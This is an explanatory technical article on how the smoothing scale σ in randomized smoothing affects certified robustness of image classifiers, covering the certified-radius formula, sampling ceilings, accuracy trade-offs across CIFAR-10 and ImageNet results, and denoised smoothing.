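# Choosing the smoothing scale for certified robustness against adversarial examples

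## What is a smoothing scale, and what does a certificate promise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Typically, an attacker adds a pattern to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice, and a neural network that recognised the original now returns another class. Battista Biggio and colleagues described this weakness in the early 2010s, as did Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the name. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they stopped the attacks then known, but stronger or just better-tuned attacks later weakened them. Stopping one attack doesn't show that a defence will stop others.

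Along with each answer, a certified defence guarantees that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter that answer. Proving this directly for a large network is very hard (for networks built from the common ReLU unit, exact verification is NP-complete). Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by certifying a different classifier, which averages the network's answers over random noise. The smoothing scale, σ, is the standard deviation of that noise. It largely determines how large a change the method can certify against and how much accuracy it loses.

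"Size" here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's coordinates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 can shift one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

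### From a base classifier to a smoothed one

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Its design does not matter. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vote share p_A is the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up.

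The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves the image by 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97, in ℓ2 distance. The changes that smoothing can protect against at this scale are smaller than 1 in practice. But almost all of the noise is perpendicular to any given change. Along the direction of the change, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, so the effect on the votes depends on the length of the change divided by σ. A change of length 0.1σ can move a vote share by at most about four percentage points, while a change of length 2.33σ can reduce a vote share of 99% to one half.

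The guarantee holds for any f, but it is of little use unless f keeps its answer when noise is added. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderate σ natural images and noisy images have almost nothing in common, so a network trained only on clean images can't be expected to label noisy ones well. Practitioners therefore train the base classifier on noisy images, usually at the same σ they will use later. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared networks with and without such training on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), and found that the guarantees were much weaker without it. Because training depends on σ, a defender usually has to choose it before training starts.

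### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class on every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. As the share approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit.

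Most work uses a simpler form. All classes other than the winner share the remaining 1 − p_A of the votes, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula reduces to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Doubling σ would double the radius if the vote share stayed the same, but the vote share usually falls under heavier noise.

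The one-sided form certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less, but the two-sided form can still certify a radius. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.4, p_B = 0.1 and the other votes are scattered over many classes, the two-sided radius is 0.26. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that the difference matters most at large σ, where noise spreads the votes out.

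### Why no smaller change can flip the answer

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the shortest proof. The proof uses a score for each class c, s_c(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)), where p_c(x) is the probability that f returns c on a noisy copy of x. It depends on the claim that s_c is 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving x by a distance r changes s_c by at most r.

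To check the claim, move x a tiny distance in some direction u. The cloud of noisy copies moves along with it. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives the rate at which p_c changes:

(1/σ) × E[h(x + σZ) (Z·u)],

where Z is standard Gaussian noise, Z·u is how far the noise points along u, and h equals 1 wherever f returns c and 0 elsewhere. Now hold p_c at its value and ask which region for class c makes this rate as large as possible. The answer is the region containing the noisy copies that lie furthest along u, which is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to u. Swapping any piece of the half-space for an equally probable piece outside it exchanges larger values of Z·u for smaller ones, and the rate drops.

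For the half-space, the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, so p_c changes at most this fast for any f. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)), so Φ⁻¹(p_c) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. The score s_c is σ times Φ⁻¹(p_c), so it changes at a rate of at most 1.

At x, the winning class leads the runner-up by s_A − s_B. A change of length r can lower s_A by at most r and raise s_B by at most r, so the winning class stays ahead as long as 2r is smaller than s_A − s_B, which is equivalent to r being smaller than R. Every other class starts further behind than the runner-up, so it can't overtake the winning class within this radius either.

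Passing the vote share through Φ⁻¹ makes large certified radii possible. Salman and colleagues also bound how fast the raw vote share can change, but the certificate from that bound cannot exceed 0.63σ, even if every vote agrees. The transformed score has no such limit, so the radius can keep growing as the vote becomes more lopsided.

Cohen and colleagues' own proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses. They also proved that the formula is the best possible, because for any change longer than R there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer flips. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier introduced smoothing as a provable defence under the name PixelDP, using inequalities from differential privacy (the theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one record), and trained the first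 certifiably robust ImageNet classifier with it. Bai Li and colleagues then obtained a larger radius with tools from information theory. Both radii were smaller than the best possible one, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019.

The certificate is "best possible" only if nothing is known about f beyond the votes at x. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme one-dimensional example in which f returns −1 on an interval around zero and +1 everywhere else, and the interval catches just under half of the noise centred at zero. Noise centred anywhere else hits the interval even less often, so g returns +1 on the whole line and no change of any size can flip it. The certified radius at zero is still tiny, because the vote there is almost tied. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that an attack exists. Using more information about the smoothed classifier can give a larger radius.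 *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for instance, uses the steepness of the vote share at x as well as its value.

### A flat boundary, where the scale drops out

Suppose the base classifier separates two classes by a flat boundary, and x lies at distance t from it. Only the noise at right angles to the boundary matters, and in that one direction it is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(t/σ). Put this into the formula:

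R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(t/σ)) = t.

The certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, t, and doesn't depend on σ. When t = 0.5, a scale of 0.25 gives a vote share of 0.977 and a scale of 1 gives 0.69, but both give a radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier is also identical to the base classifier, so smoothing has only added computing time.

When the boundary is flat, adding noise doesn't change the certified radius, because the lower vote share cancels the increase in σ. The scale matters only when something prevents this cancellation, such as a curved boundary.

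Suppose a thin spike of the wrong class comes within 0.1 of x but contains only 1% of the noise at σ = 0.25. An attacker can flip the base classifier with a change of 0.1, but the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for changes up to 0.58, because the noise is wide enough to average out the spike.

Noise can also make g give the wrong answer. Suppose the correct class occupies a strip of width 1 centered on x, so the boundary is 0.5 away on either side, and a single other class fills the rest. At σ = 0.25, the vote share is 0.954 and the radius is 0.42. At σ = 0.5, they fall to 0.68 and 0.24. At σ = 1, only 38% of the noisy copies land in the strip, so g gives the wrong answer. If the vote share could be computed exactly, the best scale for this strip would be as close to zero as possible. But it has to be estimated by sampling, and that affects which scale is best.

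### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, with a procedure that later work has largely kept:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies (they use 100) through f and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count how often f returns the candidate.
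3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on the vote share. For k votes out of n, the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. It exceeds the true vote share with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

α is the failure probability, commonly set to 0.001. At that setting, a test set of 10,000 images will have an average of at most ten overstated certificates.

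For the same observed vote share, a smaller sample size n gives a smaller certified radius. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies vote for the candidate at σ = 0.25. If that share were exact, the radius would be 0.58. With 100,000 samples, the lower bound on the share is about 0.989 and the radius is about 0.57. With 1,000 samples, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

The two-sided formula uses bounds on several classes at once. Delattre and colleagues show that the allowance α must therefore be divided among all classes, so each of ImageNet's thousand classes gets only α/1000. They give a counterexample to earlier papers that had split α in two. They propose grouping unlikely classes together before testing, so that α is divided among fewer bounds.

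Returning an answer without a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds per image, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions. A change slightly shorter than R cannot make g wrong, but it can bring the top two classes so close to a tie that the procedure usually abstains.

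### The sampling ceiling

However sure the base classifier is, n samples can prove only so much. The best outcome is that all n copies vote for the same class. If the true vote share is p, this happens with probability pⁿ, so the data can exclude, at failure probability α, only those values of p for which pⁿ is below α. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), and the largest radius that the procedure can return is

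R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This is the sampling ceiling. For α = 0.001 it works out as follows.

| Samples n | Lower bound on p | Ceiling | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

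Taking ten times as many samples raises the largest radius that can be certified by roughly half a σ, and by less with each further tenfold increase. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples per input. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.5 is 6σ, so a defender who must certify that radius realistically has to raise σ.

This ceiling makes the scale matter even for a flat boundary. If x is at distance 2 from the boundary, nearly every vote agrees at σ = 0.25, and 100,000 samples certify a radius of 0.95, less than half the true distance. At σ = 1 the vote share is 0.977, well below the ceiling, and the same number of samples certifies a radius of about 1.97. For the strip, the ceiling limits the certified radius at small scales. At σ = 0.1 the exact radius would be 0.49, but 100,000 samples can certify no more than 0.38, which is less than at σ = 0.25.

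### What certification costs

Certifying one input usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, according to Lin and colleagues. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. They use the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues measured on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. Newer hardware would reduce the time but not the number of runs per image. Most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 test images because of this computational burden, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with a built-in guarantee that needs no sampling.

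The same paper objects that even a failure probability α of 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because when all votes agree, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues also found that their results hardly depend on α.

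Some procedures need less computation, but most of them change what the user gets. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, methods that stop sampling early on easy inputs used about 5,900 and 7,300 runs on average, instead of 10,000. Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a single run of a second network, which they train to predict the vote share and then correct on held-out data. The share of images they certify correctly stays within 0.84 percentage points of that under full sampling. However, their main comparison allows every method a failure probability of 0.25, far above the customary 0.001, though an appendix tests their own method at stricter levels. Their guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out ones.

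*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) openly makes the same kind of trade. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images at the small radius of 0.14 with 2,000 runs, while the paper's substitute certified 56% with one run for the certification step. Instead of a guarantee for each input, the user gets a limit, here 5%, on how often the substitute wrongly approves an answer across all future inputs.

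### A constant answer and a correct one

A certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same near x, not that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a photograph of a cat that the base classifier calls a dog on 99% of noisy copies gets the same radius as one that it correctly calls a cat on 99% of them.

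In use, the defender sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The guarantee still helps because distance is symmetric. If the received input has a certified radius larger than r, and the attacker moved the original by at most r, then the original lies inside the certified ball and g would have given it the same answer. The attack therefore didn't change the answer, although the answer may have been wrong even without it. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who moves the input further than r. Such an attacker can look for an input where g gives a wrong label with a large certified radius. This is called a spoofed certificate, because it is mathematically valid but certifies the wrong class.

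To measure both properties with one number, researchers use certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Except for the small probability that the sampling fails, it is a lower bound on g's accuracy on that test set under any attack of size less than r. The headline result of Cohen and colleagues was 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25. They measured it on 500 images, so the standard error is about two percentage points. The remaining 51% consists of wrong answers, abstentions, and correct answers with a certified radius below 0.5.

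## How does the scale trade accuracy against the size of the guarantee?

A larger smoothing scale lets a defender certify larger radii but also makes the smoothed classifier wrong more often. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 by holding the networks fixed and changing only σ. In their base classifier, a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary image classifier labels the result. With 10,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001, certified accuracy at radius r, in per cent, was as follows:

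| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 28.58 | 19.54 | 11.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 19.34 | 14.49 | 10.30 | 7.32 | 4.89 | 2.15 |

Every zero comes from the sampling ceiling. With 10,000 copies, the ceiling is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, more than a third of the images have a correct certificate at radius 0.75, but none can have one beyond 0.80, however stable the classifier is. With 100,000 copies, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise to 1.91, so the zero at radius 1.75 could become positive, but the zeros at 2.0 and 2.5 would remain.

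The other entries follow from the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p). To certify radius r, an image needs a vote share p of at least Φ(r/σ), which falls as σ grows. For radius 0.5, the required share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. But heavier noise also lowers the vote shares, and at this radius they fall faster than the required share does, so 57% of images are certified at σ = 0.25 and only 32% at σ = 1.0. At radius 0.75, the required share is 99.87% at σ = 0.25 and 93.3% at σ = 0.5, and σ = 0.5 certifies slightly more images, reversing the order of these two scales at radius 0.5.

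Sun and colleagues ran the same test on ImageNet with larger networks.

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

On both datasets, σ = 0.5 is more accurate than σ = 1.0 at every measured radius below its ceiling, so the larger scale does better only at radii that σ = 0.5 can't certify with the number of samples used. A defender who wants radius 2.0 on ImageNet could consider drawing more samples instead of raising σ. That would take at least 218,000 copies per image at σ = 0.5, about 22 times as many as in the table. It would beat the 24.0% at σ = 1.0 only if enough images had vote shares above 99.997%, which can't be determined from the table.

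Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 18 percentage points on ImageNet and 26 on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. The drop is probably smaller on ImageNet because its images have higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues show that an image with twice the resolution can tolerate twice the noise. A classifier that works on small images at scale σ can handle images with twice the resolution if a preceding step averages each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the combined classifier gives the same answers at scale 2σ, with twice the certified radius.

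Doubling an image's resolution doubles the ℓ2 length of a change that brightens every pixel by a fixed amount, so a doubled radius covers the same visible change. By that measure, a radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels across, corresponds to 3.5 on an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels across. A scale or radius from one dataset therefore means little on another without adjusting for resolution.

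### The 2019 measurements

The trade-off already appeared in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, which used smaller networks without a denoiser, 100,000 copies per image, and a separate base classifier for each σ. Their certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
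| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |

On ImageNet, the σ = 1.0 classifier also certified 19% of images at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The summary table at the front of the paper lists the 19% under σ = 0.5, but this must be a mistake, because the largest certifiable radius at that scale is 1.91. The detailed results for radius 2.0 give 0% for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0.

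On CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 did better in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues than in the later one by Sun and colleagues. In the earlier experiment, it matched the certified accuracy of σ = 0.5 at radius 1.0 and beat it by 14% to 8% at radius 1.5, which is well below the largest radius that σ = 0.5 can certify. In the later one, it never matched σ = 0.5 at any radius that σ = 0.5 could certify. The radius at which a larger scale becomes more accurate therefore depends on the base classifier as well as on the images. One plausible reason for the difference is that Cohen and colleagues trained a network specifically for σ = 1.0, while Sun and colleagues used the same pair of ready-made networks at every scale.

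### Noise in training and noise at prediction

The 2019 experiments use two noise levels. The σ in the certificate is the level of noise the defender adds at prediction time. The level added to training images does not appear in the formula and affects the certified radius only by changing the base classifier's predictions on noisy images.

Cohen and colleagues give a reason for using the same noise level in training and prediction. The smoothed classifier is right when the base classifier f labels most noisy copies of an image correctly, so a natural aim in training is to maximise the logarithm of P(f(x + ε) = c) for each training image x with label c. Because each noisy copy counts only as right or wrong, this objective has no useful gradient for training. Replacing each count with the network's softmax score for class c, a number between 0 and 1, makes the objective differentiable. The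 logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the average log-score over noisy copies is a lower bound on the new objective. Maximising that bound is the usual cross-entropy training on noisy images. Since ε is the noise used at prediction, the training noise has the same level.

The argument supports training for correct votes, but a large radius requires the correct class to win by a wide margin. Raising its vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases the logarithm of that share by only 0.009 but increases the certified radius from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training directly for certified accuracy at a chosen radius would work better.

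They also held the prediction noise at σ = 0.5 and trained base classifiers with other amounts of noise. Certified accuracy fell whether the training noise was lower or higher. Too little seemed to hurt more than too much, probably because a network trained with too little noise has to label images noisier than any it has seen.

If the network is trained without noise, the noisy copies look very different from the images it learned from. Its votes may then be split among many classes, leaving no majority to certify, or most may go to the wrong class. If the network assigned most very noisy images to one class regardless of what they showed, the smoothed classifier would return that class for nearly every input, with large but useless certified radii.

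Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, separated the effect of training with noise from that of smoothing. They compared networks of the same architecture, trained with and without noise, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, handwritten digits and traffic signs, and attacked them with a method that Salman and colleagues had designed against smoothed classifiers. Smoothing was not effective for networks trained without noise. Training with noise gave some protection even without smoothing, though that protection has no certificate and a better attack might defeat it. As the noise increased, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, but accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this loss to training with noise, and see smoothing mainly as the step that provides the certificate.

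The 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues also found a sharp loss of certified accuracy across the scales they tried. They present this as a practical objection to smoothing, since a defender who wants useful radii has to spend compute retraining the network and accept lower accuracy on clean images.

Their alternative is meant to avoid the retraining. It approximates the network near x by a linear function, calculates how noise would change the final scores, and draws votes from the resulting distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. The derivation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.25 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, and such noise changes the answers of networks trained on clean images the most. Lin and colleagues argue separately that the certificates are valid, but their statistical bound covers only the error of sampling from the approximate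 distribution. The certificates still depend on that distribution not overstating the real vote share.

### Why training with noise can cost accuracy

Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the accuracy loss. They model a classifier trained with noise as a weighted vote among the training examples. Each example votes for its own label, with a weight given by the noise density centered on that example, and the classifier predicts the label with the greatest total weight at each point.

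At small σ, every training example outweighs all the others combined at its own location, so the model can reproduce any labelling of the training set. Above some critical scale, it provably cannot reproduce every labelling, because at one or more examples the neighbours together carry more weight than the example itself. If such an example has one label and all its neighbours have another, the model predicts the neighbours' label.

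One illustration uses nine points in the plane, one labelled −1 and the rest +1, with noise spread evenly over a disc around each point. With a radius of 1/8, no disc reaches another point, so all nine keep their labels. With a radius of 2, the discs around three of the +1 points cover the −1 point, which is outvoted three to one and relabelled +1.

The theorem is too weak to explain much of the loss in the tables. It guarantees that *some* labelling becomes impossible, but that labelling may be one nobody wants, such as one where a single cat photograph is labelled "truck" among near-identical cats. The critical scale can also be large. For Gaussian noise, a neighbour at distance d has weight exp(−d²/2σ²) relative to the example itself. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the others can outweigh one of them only if at least one lies within about 4.65σ. At σ = 0.25 this is a distance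 of 1.16, or typically about 5 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value. Few images are likely to have a neighbour that close with a different label. Yet the 2019 networks lost six points of accuracy when σ rose from 0.12 to 0.25.

The model also leaves out how a real network generalises from noisy images. The experiments of Gao and colleagues are better evidence that noisy training lowers accuracy than the theorem is.

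### Removing the noise first

In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser in front of the classifier, a method called denoised smoothing. The base classifier becomes

f(x + ε) = classify(denoise(x + ε)).

The certificate needs no new proof, because the denoiser becomes part of the base classifier. The classifier can be an ordinary network that was never trained on noisy images, as long as the denoiser returns something close to a clean image. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later used diffusion models as denoisers, and Sun and colleagues follow this method in their baselines.

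A diffusion model suits this task because it learns to remove noise at many levels. Its training mixes a clean image x with standard Gaussian noise Z in proportions that depend on a step number t:

√ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) Z.

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of it remains. Smoothing produces x + σZ instead. Multiplying that by √ᾱₜ gives √ᾱₜ x + σ√ᾱₜ Z, which matches the diffusion model's own mixture when

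σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, or equivalently ᾱₜ = 1/(1 + σ²).

The smoothing scale σ determines the step t at which the diffusion model starts denoising. The defender finds the t that satisfies σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱₜ and runs the model once from that step. Many diffusion models expect pixel values between −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1, and stretching the range doubles σ. For such a model, original scales of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to ᾱₜ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

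One diffusion model and one classifier can serve every scale, so the defender can choose σ after training or compare several values without retraining. However, the base classifier is slower. Sun and colleagues needed 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 10,000 noisy copies on an RTX 4090 card. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for 100,000 copies on an older card, so each copy now takes about nine times as long.

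On ImageNet, the denoiser allows roughly twice as much noise for the same accuracy. The denoised classifier is right on 56% of images at σ = 1.0, and the 2019 classifier was right on 57% at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the gain shrinks as σ rises. At σ = 0.25 the denoised classifier reaches 87%, which is higher than the 2019 classifier's accuracy at half that noise. It leads by 73% to 66% at σ = 0.5, but only by 48% to 47% at σ = 1.0. In these results, accuracy still falls with every increase in σ on both datasets.

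At larger radii, the denoised CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1.0 does worse than the 2019 network. It certifies 32% of images at radius 0.5 and 10% at radius 1.5, while the 2019 network certifies 34% and 14%. The two studies also differ in sample size, but this should account for little of the gap because the votes needed for these radii are far below the ceiling.

The more likely cause is that the denoiser blurs very noisy images. A denoiser that minimises squared error returns, in a single pass, the average of all clean images that could have produced its input. Those images look alike when the noise is light, so their average is sharp, but under heavy noise they may include different objects, and the average is a blur that an ordinary classifier was never trained to label. Fine-tuning can adapt the classifier to such images, and Sun and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues as showing that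 it helps significantly. Denoised smoothing can therefore do better than it does with ready-made networks.

### The best scale differs from image to image

The tables average over a whole test set, so they don't show how differently individual images respond to σ. Sun and colleagues looked for the σ that gave each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius, using a fixed denoiser and classifier from Carlini and colleagues. The best values were spread widely across the range. They also plotted the radius against σ for five images, and the curves peaked at different values of σ.

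Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 show that any single scale is too small for some test images and too large for others, and they give a minimum for how many. At σ = 0.5, 28.58% of images are correctly certified at radius 1.0. With 10,000 noisy copies, no image can be certified beyond radius 0.80 at σ = 0.25, so that scale is too small for all of these images. But raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 86.61% to 73.49%, so at least 13% of images get the right answer at σ = 0.25 but not at σ = 0.5. At least 39% get the right answer at σ = 0.25 but not at σ = 1.0.

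The choice of scale also matters more for some images than for others. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two invented images. The first has certified radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at scales 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so only the middle scale gives any guarantee. The second has radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the same scales, so a poor choice reduces the radius by only 0.1.

If a defender could choose the best scale for each image, certified accuracy would at least match the highest entry in every column of the CIFAR-10 table at once: 86.61% at radius 0, 57.02% at 0.5, 28.58% at 1.0 and 7.32% at 1.75. This is a hypothetical target for adaptive methods. It assumes that the defender knows which scale gives the right label, and it ignores that an attacker's change to the image could also change the chosen scale.

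Part of the spread comes from the sampling ceiling, which favours larger scales for images far from any class boundary. With more noisy copies, the best σ for such an image could be smaller. An image whose answer changes under moderate noise gains nothing from the higher ceiling at larger scales, because its original answer loses the majority there before the ceiling matters.

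## When is a scale too large for the data?

A scale σ is too large for a class when the base classifier assigns most noisy copies of that class's images to other classes. In many dimensions this can happen even at a small σ, because the length of the noise vector in d dimensions is about σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. The noisy copies of an image x therefore lie close to a sphere of radius σ√d around x, and almost none lie near x itself.

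### A class that fills a ball

Suppose the inputs have d = 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and the base classifier returns class A inside a ball of radius ρ = 10 and class B everywhere outside it. A noisy copy of the ball's centre stays in class A if its noise is shorter than 10. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, or about 55.4σ, so about half of the copies fall outside the ball when σ reaches ρ/√d, or about 0.18.

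The squared length of the noise, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the vote share of A at the centre is P(χ²_d ≤ ρ²/σ²). Substituting this share for p in R = σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the exact certified radius. The last column shows the typical certified radius with 100,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001.

| σ | Vote share of A at the centre | Exact radius | Radius with 100,000 copies |
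|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 8.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | almost 100% | 5.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.15 | almost 100% | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.17 | 99.9999% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.175 | 99.2% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.18 | 58% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.185 | 3% | none | none |

The exact radius approaches the true distance of 10 at very small scales and, as with the strip earlier, keeps falling as σ grows. The sampling ceiling of 3.81σ produces the peak of 0.65 near σ = 0.17, where the exact radius drops below that ceiling. A million samples would raise the peak only to about 0.73, and certifying the exact radius of 2.3 at σ = 0.15 would take more than 10⁵⁰ samples.

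The same holds for every convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Ehrhard's inequality, a theorem about the Gaussian probability of convex sets, implies that the exact certified radius at a point inside such a region never increases with σ. A larger scale can help in these regions only by raising the ceiling. This result doesn't apply to the earlier example, where noise averages out a thin spike of the wrong class, because the spike makes the surrounding region non-convex.

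Class A's region also shrinks before it disappears. Noise added to a point at distance a from the centre is almost perpendicular to the line back to the centre, so the noisy copy lies about √(a² + σ²d) from the centre. Class A keeps its majority only where this distance is below ρ, so its smoothed region is a ball of radius √(ρ² − σ²d). That radius is 8.3 at σ = 0.1, 5.6 at σ = 0.15 and 3.3 at σ = 0.17.

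When σ is above 0.18, the smoothed classifier returns B even at the centre of the ball. At σ = 0.25, almost all copies fall outside the ball, and a sample of 100,000 certifies B with the largest possible radius, 0.95. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) use a similar ball to show that the certified radius for the wrong class keeps growing as σ increases.

### Other shapes

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to any class region that fits inside a ball of radius R, even if it consists of separate pieces. Enlarging a region can only add votes for its class, so the full ball is the best case. With c classes, a class needs a vote share of at least 1/c to win, and the paper proves that no point reaches this share once

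σ > R√(c/d).

For the ball above and ten classes, this gives 0.57, about three times the scale at which the class disappears. The factor √c is mostly slack in high dimensions, because the vote share at the centre falls so quickly as the scale grows that needing a tenth of the votes rather than half makes little difference to when the class disappears. Mohapatra and colleagues also computed the vanishing scale numerically for two classes and a ball of radius 1, and it fell from 0.651 in 3 dimensions to 0.141 in 50.

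They also plot the certified radius at the centre of the ball, where it rises with σ before it falls. They attribute the rise to the factor σ in the formula. With exact vote shares the radius does not rise, so the rise they plot presumably comes from a limit on the vote share in their calculation, which acts like the sampling ceiling.

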